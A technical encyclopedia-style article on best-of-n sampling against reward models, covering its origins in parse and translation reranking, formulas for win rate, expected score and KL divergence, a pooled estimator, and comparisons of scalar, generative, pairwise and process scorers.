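# Best-of-n sampling against reward models as an alignment method

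## What best-of-n sampling is and where it came from

Best-of-n sampling is a way of getting better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each of them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. When the scores represent what people prefer, the method is a form of alignment because it moves the system's output towards what its users or developers want. It is about the simplest alignment method, and researchers use it both in working systems and as a baseline for more elaborate techniques.

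### The procedure

For a prompt *x*, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw n responses independently from the language model. These are the candidates.
2. Score each candidate with a reward model, *r*.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

In symbols:

$$y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} = y_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_i)$$

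Here π_ref is the *reference model*, the language model that supplies the candidates. It is usually a model that already follows instructions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the same formal definition.

Suppose n = 4 and the prompt asks why bread goes stale. The scores below are made up.

| Candidate | Score | Predicted chance that a person prefers candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
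| 1. "It dries out." | 0.4 | 82% |
| 2. A short account of how starch hardens, with a tip on storage | 1.9 | – |
| 3. An answer that blames mould | −0.7 | 93% |
| 4. A correct answer that rambles | 1.2 | 67% |

The method returns candidate 2. The last column follows from the way developers train reward models.

### Reward models and measures of success

A *reward model* gives a response a score that predicts preference. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people, or another AI system, which of the two is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the whole to minimise

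$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *y_w* is the response that the person preferred and *y_l* the other one. Behind this loss stands the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their scores. The difference is therefore the log-odds of being preferred. A gap of 0.7 means odds of about two to one, and a gap of 2.6 means about thirteen to one.

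The absolute level of a reward model's score has no meaning, because pairwise data identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. Stiennon and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

Best-of-n sampling selects responses using a *proxy reward*, an imperfect measure of what people want. Experiments need a separate measure of true quality, the *gold reward*, which comes from human judges or from a stronger reward model that isn't used for selection. Liu and colleagues write the true utility of a response as the learned reward plus an error term. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore favours both good responses and those the reward model overrates. *Overoptimization* occurs when the effect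 of overrating dominates, so that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

Two further quantities appear in almost every experiment. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a method's response to a comparator's, with a tie counting as half: 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses make a win rate of 60%. The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution over responses lies from another, here from the reference model:

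$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a method ruled out half of the reference model's responses, by probability, and doubled the probability of every other response, its distribution would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats, away from the reference model's. Best-of-n also defines a distribution over responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes it as a new policy that equals the reference model at n = 1 and moves away from it as n and the reward increase.

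### Only the order of the scores matters

The method uses the scores only to find the largest one, so any increasing transformation, such as doubling every score, adding ten to it or taking its exponential, leaves the same candidate on top. The transformation can differ between prompts, since the method never compares answers to different prompts. This is convenient because pairwise training leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores for each prompt.

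Reinforcement learning, the main alternative use of a reward model, is more sensitive to the scale of the scores than best-of-n sampling is. Its usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference model. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty, so rescaling the scores changes the trained model.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) expresses the same point algebraically, with the best-of-n policy as the reference model reweighted by a power function of the reward's quantile. A response's quantile *u* is the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. If no two responses tie, a given draw wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability *u*^(n−1). Any of the n draws could win, so the method multiplies the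 response's probability by n·*u*^(n−1). This factor depends on the response's rank but not on the size of its score. With n = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely as before, and one at the very top becomes four times as likely.

When best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring response under a single reward model, the choice depends only on the order of the scores. The scale of the scores does matter if the rule averages scores from several reward models or withholds an answer when the best score is too low.

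### The weights stay as they were

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model's parameters. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a model that answers questions by browsing the web, and describes it as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no additional training but more computation for each answer. Skipping reinforcement learning can save a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues report that this training took about 320 GPU-days for their model of 6.7 billion parameters. Best-of-n still requires someone to train a reward model, and the system must generate n responses to every prompt.

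Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model's weights, so its effect ends when the operator switches selection off. Anyone who copies the weights without the reward model gets the reference model, including any faults that selection had masked. But an operator can swap the reward model or change n at any time without retraining the language model, and can add selection to a model that has already gone through other alignment training. Nakano and colleagues drew candidates both from a model trained to imitate human demonstrations and from one they had trained further with reinforcement learning.

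### Names for the method

The literature writes best-of-n, best-of-N, BoN and, in *V-STaR* (2024), Best-of-k for the same procedure. Three other names need more care.

*Reranking* is the oldest and broadest term. It covers any system in which a second model reorders the outputs of a first, however they were produced. Best-of-n is the case in which the outputs are random samples and the system keeps only the top-ranked one.

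*Sample-and-rank* comes from work on chatbots, where it often involves no reward model. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) defines it as drawing several samples and keeping the one with the highest probability under the language model itself. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) introduced the chatbot Meena and reported that drawing 20 samples instead of 1 raised a human rating of how sensible and specific its replies were by about ten percentage points. The same paper left other ranking functions to future work, and a reward model is one such function.

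Best-of-n is also called *rejection sampling*, which is misleading because statisticians use that name for a different algorithm. Stiennon and colleagues wrote of "best-of-N rejection sampling", and Nakano and colleagues used "rejection sampling" and "best-of-n" interchangeably. In statistics, rejection sampling produces exact samples from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly. It draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of the target density to the easier distribution's density, repeating until it accepts one. The number of draws is random, and each draw is accepted or rejected independently of the others. Best-of-n instead draws a fixed number of candidates, compares them with one another and always returns one. Its output distribution changes with n, whereas the target distribution in rejection sampling is fixed.

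The bread example shows the difference. Suppose the target is the reference model reweighted by *e* to the power of the reward, and no response can score above 2.5. A true rejection sampler that drew candidate 1 first would accept it with probability *e*^(0.4 − 2.5), about 12%. If it did, it would return "It dries out" and stop without drawing candidate 2.

### From n-best lists to reward models

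The idea of using one model to choose among another's outputs is older than large language models. Researchers on parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical structure, worked with *n-best lists*, the n analyses a parser rates as most probable. In 1997, *A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models* measured how accurate a parser would be if a perfect selector chose from its top parses, and concluded that reranking the top 20 deserved research.

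Collins introduced such rerankers in 2000, and Collins and Koo gave the full account in 2005 in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*. Their second model added the base parser's log-probability to a score from some 500,000 other features of the parse tree and returned the parse with the highest total, the same arg max as in best-of-n. On newspaper text, the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, rose from 88.2% to 89.75%. One of their two training losses penalises each worse parse that scores close to or above the best one. For a list of two candidates, this is exactly the reward model loss given above. Their model used the base parser's probability to score each parse, whereas standard best-of-n ignores how probable a candidate was under the reference model once it has been sampled.

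Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, contrast the average of 27 candidates per sentence used in parsing with the 1,000 or more needed for a reasonable gain in translation. They also observed that only the quality of the top-ranked translation counts, so a reranker can misorder the bad candidates without affecting the result. A reward model in best-of-n can likewise misorder the bad responses without changing which one is selected.

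A reranker can only choose from the candidates on its list. Collins and Koo noted that the correct parse was sometimes missing, and in 2004 Och, Gildea and colleagues, in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured how much an ideal selection could improve a Chinese–English system. They used BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations. The system's first choice scored 31.6, and an ideal selection from 1,024 candidates would have scored 45.3. This overstates the possible gain, because they used the same references to select the translations and to score them. When they selected with one reference and scored with the other three, the ideal selection improved the score only from 28.3 to 31.7. Actual rerankers gained even less. Shen and colleagues cite 32.9 as the best result of the earlier project on the same data, against the baseline of 31.6. Best-of-n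 is likewise limited by the quality of the reward model and by *coverage*, how much probability the reference model gives to good responses.

Most of these systems found their candidates by search, which yields a list of distinct, highly probable outputs. Researchers adopted random sampling later and gradually. *Improving Neural Parsing by Disentangling Model Combination and Reranking Effects* (2017) mentions an earlier neural parser that reranked samples instead of the usual k-best list. In 2020 human preference became the criterion for choosing among samples. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare reward models with automatic metrics for summaries, and *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models* (2020) ranked sampled story continuations by predicted human preference.

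Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied the method to mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and trained a *verifier*, a model that outputs the probability that a solution is correct. To do this, they fine-tuned a generator for two passes over the training problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier on the labelled solutions. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to a new problem and returned the one the verifier rated highest. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, but gave no improvement when there were few training problems.

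A verifier is trained on labels that record whether a solution is correct, while a preference-trained reward model learns from comparisons. Correctness labels are also flawed, because a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier much smaller than the generator worked remarkably well, and took this as a sign that it may often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly. When they fine-tuned the generator for longer, its single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples was right soon fell because the samples had become too alike. The 6-billion-parameter verifier's performance rose up to 400 samples and then declined.

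WebGPT followed at the end of 2021. It sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and selected the one that a reward model trained on human comparisons scored highest. Its best version used this selection without reinforcement learning.

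## Predicting what more samples buy

Simple probability can predict much about the effect of drawing 4, 16 or 64 samples, as WebGPT did, before anyone runs the system. The table gives the standard figures for an idealised case.

| n | Win rate against a single draw | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence from the reference model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
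| 2 | 66.7% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 2.07 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 3.17 |

The win rates and KL figures are upper bounds, and real systems' win rates usually fall well below the bound. The expected scores assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

### The win rate against a single draw

Suppose a judge compares the best-of-n response with one fresh draw from the reference model, and the judge ranks responses exactly as the reward model does. The n candidates and the fresh draw make n + 1 independent draws, and if no two tie, each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh draw is therefore the best, and wins, with probability 1/(n+1). Otherwise the reward model picks the best response from among the candidates, and best-of-n wins. Its win rate is n/(n+1), which *Theoretical guarantees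 on the best-of-n alignment policy* describes as n-to-1 chances of winning.

This argument doesn't depend on the prompt, the language model or the shape of the score distribution, so the win rate for a given n is the same for every prompt. Best-of-n loses with probability 1/(n+1), so doubling n roughly halves the losses, and the gains in win rate soon become small. The first three extra samples add 30 percentage points, while the 48 between n = 16 and n = 64 add about four.

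Disagreement between the reward model and the judge usually matters most in practice. Human judges preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single draws only 68% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that disagreement lowers the win rate by at most n times the rate at which the reward model and the judge rank pairs of ordinary draws differently, because selection multiplies a response's probability by at most n.

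Even a reward model that had learned people's preferences perfectly would fall short of the ceiling on win rate, because people are inconsistent. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the rewards on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds units, the win rate is about 69% at n = 4 and 87% at n = 64, compared with ceilings of 80% and 98.5%.

Ties also lower the win rate. Suppose the reference model has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. With many samples, best-of-n almost always returns the good answer, but half of the single draws are also good and tie with it. The win rate therefore approaches 75% rather than 100%. When distinct responses all have distinct scores, the shortfall approaches half the probability that the reference model gives to its best response as n grows. This effect is negligible for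 long, open-ended answers: if no response has a probability above one in a thousand, ties lower the win rate by at most 0.75 of a percentage point at n = 16. Ties are far more common when a judge marks answers only as right or wrong. A model that is already right 60% of the time can then win at most 70% of comparisons with its own single draws, however many samples it takes.

The formula also requires the comparator to be a draw from the reference model under the same settings. Even a different sampling temperature invalidates it, and against a different model the win rate depends on more than n. If the comparator's response sits at quantile *v* among the reference model's responses to the prompt, best-of-n loses only when all n candidates fall below that point, so it wins with probability 1 − *v*^n. When the comparator is the reference model itself, *v* is uniform between 0 and 1, and 1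 − *v*^n averages n/(n+1). A stronger model's responses cluster at the high quantiles, where best-of-n wins less often. Four samples win 94% of the time against a response at the median but 4% of the time against one at the 99th percentile, where 64 samples win 47% of the time. If the comparator's response is better than anything the reference model writes, more samples don't help.

Many published win rates come from benchmarks in the style of AlpacaEval, which compare every system with a fixed strong model such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block extend their guarantee to that setting, but only by assuming a limit L on how much more probable any response is under the comparator than under the reference model. The part of their error bound that comes from reward model mistakes then grows by a factor of L. A win rate against an outside model therefore can't be predicted from n alone and must be measured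 for each pair of models.

### The expected score

A win rate counts a narrow victory and a crushing one alike. The expected score of the returned response also reflects the size of the improvement. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores that the reference model's responses to one prompt receive. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n is μ + σ·*m*_n, where

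$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n\, \phi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The third column of the table gives *m*_n.

A short proof, which *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* sets out, shows how slowly this quantity grows. For any *t* > 0,

$$e^{t\,m_n} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e^{t z_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_i}\big] \;=\; n\,e^{t^2/2}$$

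The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of n positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms gives *m*_n ≤ (log n)/*t* + *t*/2. The right side is smallest at *t* = √(2 log n), which gives *m*_n ≤ √(2 log n). The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as n grows.

At the values of n that people use, though, the square root is a poor estimate. It gives 1.67, 2.35 and 2.88 at n = 4, 16 and 64, where the true values are 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses a version with a correction term,

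$$\sqrt{2\log n} - \frac{\log\log n + \log 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\log n}}$$

which errs in the other direction, with 0.81, 1.60 and 2.20. It is better to take the number from a table and use the square root only as a guide to the shape of the curve. Going from 1 sample to 4 adds 1.03 standard deviations, from 4 to 16 adds 0.74, and from 16 to 64 adds a little under 0.6. To gain one more full standard deviation beyond n = 64 takes roughly 1,400 samples.

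The same quantity connects n to the penalty in reinforcement learning. Ideally, KL-penalised training multiplies each response's probability by *e*^(r/β), up to a normalising constant, where β is the weight of the penalty. *Sample, Don't Search* shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates this distribution with β equal to σ divided by the corrected expression above. If the exact values of *m*_n replace that expression, moving from 4 samples to 64 is like dividing β by a little over two.

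The relevant σ in these forecasts is the spread of scores among responses to a single prompt, and it varies from prompt to prompt. If the reference model writes nearly the same thing every time, σ is close to zero and extra samples barely help. The scores also need not follow a normal distribution. Extra samples help more than the table suggests if the scores have a long upper tail, and less if there is a maximum score. In the extreme case, where a right response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the expected best score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^n, where *p* is the chance that one sample is right. With *p* = 0.1, this is 34%, 81% and 99.9% at n = 4, 16 and 64.

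### The distance from the reference model

Researchers usually plot the gain from an alignment method against the resulting model's KL divergence from the reference model, because they think a model that stays closer to the reference keeps more of its other abilities. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses the divergence to measure how much optimization a method has done.

For best-of-n the usual figure follows from the factor n·*u*^(n−1) by which selection reweights a response at quantile *u* when there are no ties. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses that the method returns. The quantile of a returned response is the largest of n uniform random numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. Hence

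$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-n can be compared with a rule that keeps sampling until a response lands in the top fraction *f* of the reference model's responses, which has a divergence of −log *f*. Best-of-4, at 0.64 nats, is about as far from the reference model as sampling until a response lands in the top 53%. Best-of-16 corresponds to the top 16% and best-of-64 to the top 4%.

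The formula depends only on n, while estimating the divergence of a trained model takes many samples. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020, OpenAI's post repeated it, and several later papers quoted it as exact. The derivation, however, assumes that responses are continuous, so the model never writes the same one twice. But real responses are strings of discrete tokens, and some of them have substantial probability.

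*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* showed in 2024 that the formula log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model. One can picture the reference model as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and looking up the response whose interval contains it, with the intervals ordered by reward and each as wide as its response is probable. Best-of-n draws n numbers and looks up the largest. The KL divergence between the distribution of that largest number and that of a single draw is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. But many numbers lead to the same response, so the lookup discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this principle in a more general proof that also covers other measures of divergence. According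 to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), that proof also drops the requirement that every response have a different reward.

The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. In the example with one good and one bad answer, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The true value can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any n, because selection can at most double the probability of the good answer. The formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps rising as n grows.

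For long responses the correction hardly matters. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a million and n = 64, that is 0.008 nats. This is why *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* can call the continuous assumption mild. Short factual answers are a different matter. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", *Theoretical guarantees* found the formula loose even at n of about 20, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. It proposes an estimate that uses ε, the probability that the reference model gave to the returned response:

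$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big] + \big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big]\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

When ε is tiny, this formula reduces to the old one. In the two-answer example at n = 4, it gives 0.50, which is much closer to the true 0.46 than the old formula's result. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials suggest that its average never falls below the true divergence, though nobody has proved this.

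Published plots that use the old formula overstate how far best-of-n is from the reference model, so the method's real trade-off is at least as good as they show.

### How much each nat buys

Both the expected score and the KL divergence grow with log n, so either can be used to predict the other. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL), where KL is the divergence. At n = 4, 16 and 64 this limit is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 standard deviations, and best-of-n reaches 91–93% of it. Mroueh proved that a limit of the same square-root form holds whenever the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

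*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces this bound with an exact expression that requires no assumption about the reward. The largest possible gain equals the penalty weight times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the reference model and the optimally aligned one. This expression reduces to the square-root rule when scores are normally distributed, but generally differs from it. On one safety task and one summarization task, the gains from best-of-n closely tracked the exact limit.

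Best-of-n doesn't always come close to the highest average reward possible at its divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At n = 4, best-of-n raises the average reward by about 0.15, while the best distribution at the same divergence would raise it by about 0.23. The gap closes only when n reaches about 50. Best-of-n uses only the responses' ranks, so it makes the middling response more likely along with the excellent one. Win rate depends only on rank, and *BoNBoN Alignment* shows that with continuous rewards, best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the best win rate possible at its divergence.

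### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

Formulas can't predict how well a particular reward model will do on particular prompts. Measuring this requires sampling responses, selecting among them with the proxy reward and scoring the selected ones with the gold reward. The obvious method is to draw n candidates, record the winner's gold score and repeat, but this is wasteful because each measurement uses n responses and each value of n needs a separate batch.

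Nakano and colleagues describe a better estimator in an appendix to the WebGPT paper. For each prompt, draw a pool of N responses, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and give every response both a proxy score and a gold score. Then imagine running best-of-n on every possible subset of n responses from the pool, and average the gold scores of the winners. There is no need to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the pool from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. The *i*-th response wins exactly those subsets whose other n − 1 members all rank below it, and there are C(*i*−1, n−1) of them out of C(N, n). If *g*_i is its gold score, the estimate is

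$$\hat G_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; g_i$$

For example, if four responses have gold scores of 2, 5, 4 and 6, listed from lowest to highest proxy reward, the proxy has ranked the middle two in the wrong order. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs, and the four responses have the higher proxy reward in 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them, respectively. The estimated gold score for best-of-2 is therefore (0·2 + 1·5 + 2·4 + 3·6)/6 = 31/6, or 5.17, compared with an average of 4.25 for a single draw. Changing the weights gives estimates for other values of n from the same four responses.

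| n | Weight on gold score 2 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 4 | Weight on 6 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.00 |

Averaging such estimates over many prompts gives an unbiased curve for every n up to N. The saving is greatest when n is small. For example, a pool of 64 responses contains 635,376 subsets of four but splits into only 16 separate groups of four. The gold score can be any measure of a single response, such as correctness or length. It can also record whether the response beats a given answer from another model, which gives a win rate that cannot be predicted from n alone.

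The estimator becomes noisy as n approaches N, and it can't predict results for n beyond N. The top-ranked response has weight n/N, so in a pool of 64 it accounts for a quarter of the estimate at n = 16 and all of it at n = 64. The points on the curve also come from the same responses, so the curve looks smoother than the evidence warrants. Resampling the prompts gives a better measure of the uncertainty, and a pool several times larger than the largest n makes the estimates at large n more reliable.

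A more serious problem arises when the gold score also comes from a model. Scoring the winners with the same reward model that selected them would show improvement at every n, whatever the quality of the answers. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model trained on a separate part of the comparison data. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate quality at large enough n, where selection starts to favour answers that both models overrate and a real fall in quality can look like a gain.

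## Choosing and testing the reward model

The win rate reaches its ceiling of n/(n+1) only when the reward model ranks responses exactly as the judge does. Real reward models make mistakes, and a better one can raise the win rate more than drawing several times as many samples.

### How scorer quality limits the gain

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose that the proxy and gold rewards of the reference model's responses to one prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. A response with a proxy reward of *z* then has an expected gold reward of ρ*z*. The best-of-n response has an expected proxy reward of *m*_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so its expected gold reward is ρ·*m*_n.

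The correlation also determines how often the two rewards agree on which of two responses is better. The difference in proxy reward and the difference in gold reward have the same correlation ρ, and two such normal variables have the same sign with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The win rate against a single draw is the average of Φ(ρ*M*/√(2 − ρ²)), where *M* is the largest of n standard normal draws.

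| Correlation ρ | Pairwise agreement | Gold gain at n = 4 | Gold gain at n = 16 | Gold gain at n = 64 | Win rate at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 74% |
| 0.71 | 75% | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.93 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 94% |

With a reward model at 67% agreement, best-of-16 sampling raises the gold reward by 0.88 standard deviations and wins about 74% of comparisons. At 75% agreement, it raises the gold reward by 1.25 standard deviations and wins 83%. The weaker reward model would need nearly 100 samples to match that.

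Agreement with individual human labels understates a reward model's quality, because the labels contain errors too. If the reward model is right on 75% of pairs and the labels are right on 80%, with independent errors, the measured agreement is only 65%.

In this calculation, best-of-n captures a share ρ of the possible gain at every n. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured both quantities for five language models that chose among four answers to each of about 500 prompts. Their correlations with the reference labels within a prompt were 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and they captured 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. These shares are close to the correlations. In two other tests in the paper, however, small judges with correlations of 0.29 captured only about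 2% of the improvement, though one of those tests had just 24 prompts.

The calculation also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest scores as elsewhere. Under that assumption, more samples always help. Overoptimization occurs when the assumption fails.

### Accuracy within a prompt and near the top

Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't benefit from a reward model's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones. A correlation computed over all prompts still reflects that ability. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The overall correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation within a prompt was 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random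 choice, and captured 21% of the possible gain. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

Easy comparisons inflate the figures further. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to the candidates for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured share to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but barely changed the captured share, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which such a function preserves. For the same reason, Sriraman and Block measure reward model error by disagreements over pairs of responses to the same prompt rather than by squared error, which changes with the scale of the scores.

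Some other uses of a reward model do depend on comparisons between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied how to select training data from a pool that covers many prompts. The set selected with the model that ranked best within prompts was rated lower than the set selected with a model trained to get each prompt's average right. A reward model that is good for filtering data may therefore not be good for best-of-n.

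Pairwise accuracy within a prompt can still mislead, because it counts every pair equally. Suppose a reward model ranks 16 candidates perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%, but returns the worst answer. A second reward model that ranks the best eight correctly and reverses the order of the bottom eight has an accuracy of only 77%, but returns the best answer.

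Several benchmarks count a reward model as correct only when it scores the best response above all the others. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, uses four responses per prompt and reports this stricter score alongside pairwise accuracy. If a reward model had an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three comparisons with the best response right, it would rank that response first 51% of the time.

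### Kinds of scorer

A *scalar reward model*, the kind that Stiennon and colleagues trained, takes the prompt and one response in a single pass and outputs a number. Scoring n candidates takes n passes and generates no text, so this option needs the least compute for a given model size. Exact ties are rare because the output is continuous.

A *generative reward model* is a language model that receives a prompt, a response and a set of criteria, reasons about the response in words, and ends with a score, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Developers can change the criteria by editing the prompt. The reasoning takes time and doesn't always help. In one small test, by Landesberg on 300 prompts, asking a judge to think step by step raised its output from 6 tokens to 287 per answer and lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%. Reasoning may matter more where a response can be checked line by line.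 In *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 90% on mathematics, against 78% for a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, but the scalar model had the higher average over all six subject areas, 84% to 80%.

Coarse scores are a practical problem with written ratings. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Two-thirds of the pairs tied, and there was nearly always a tie for first place, so selection was largely random. In a sample of 500 prompts, scoring each response five times and averaging cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Rescoring only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, gave most of the improvement in accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

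In a *pairwise tournament*, the judge compares candidates two at a time instead of giving each a numerical score. Each win earns a point, and the user receives the candidate with the most points. A full round-robin needs n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for n = 4 and 2,016 for n = 64. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so careful practitioners run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. A knockout needs only n − 1 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate.

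The evidence on tournaments conflicts. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that direct comparison cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%, although some very easy pairs inflated both shares. In round-robins among four candidates, comparisons did worse than separate scores, at 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% against 80% for GPT-5, and used more than twice as many tokens. The round-robin tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so a team considering a tournament should test both formats with its own judge.

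A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. To use one for best-of-n, the developer must turn the step scores into a single number, for example by taking the lowest score or multiplying them all. The choice affects which candidate wins. A solution with 20 steps rated 0.97 has a product of 0.54, while one with five steps rated 0.90 has a product of 0.59. The shorter solution therefore wins if the scores are multiplied, but loses if the lowest score is used.

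Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, compared these scorers on a benchmark called JETTS. For each prompt they generated ten responses, nine by random sampling and one by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. On their scale, 0 is the result of always returning the greedy response and 1 is perfect selection. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.18 and the best scalar reward model 0.11. Random choice scored −0.19, and four of the ten judges also did worse than the greedy response. A process reward model was best at choosing which partial solutions to extend, scoring 0.20 against 0.14 for the best judge, but this advantage may not carry over to best-of-n, which scores complete solutions.

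| Scorer | Work for 16 candidates | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 passes, no generated text | Gives no reason for a score, so biases are hard to spot |
| Generative reward model | 16 written assessments, about 4,600 tokens at 287 each | Many tied scores |
| Pairwise tournament | 120 comparisons, or 240 in both orders | Verdicts depend on the order of presentation |
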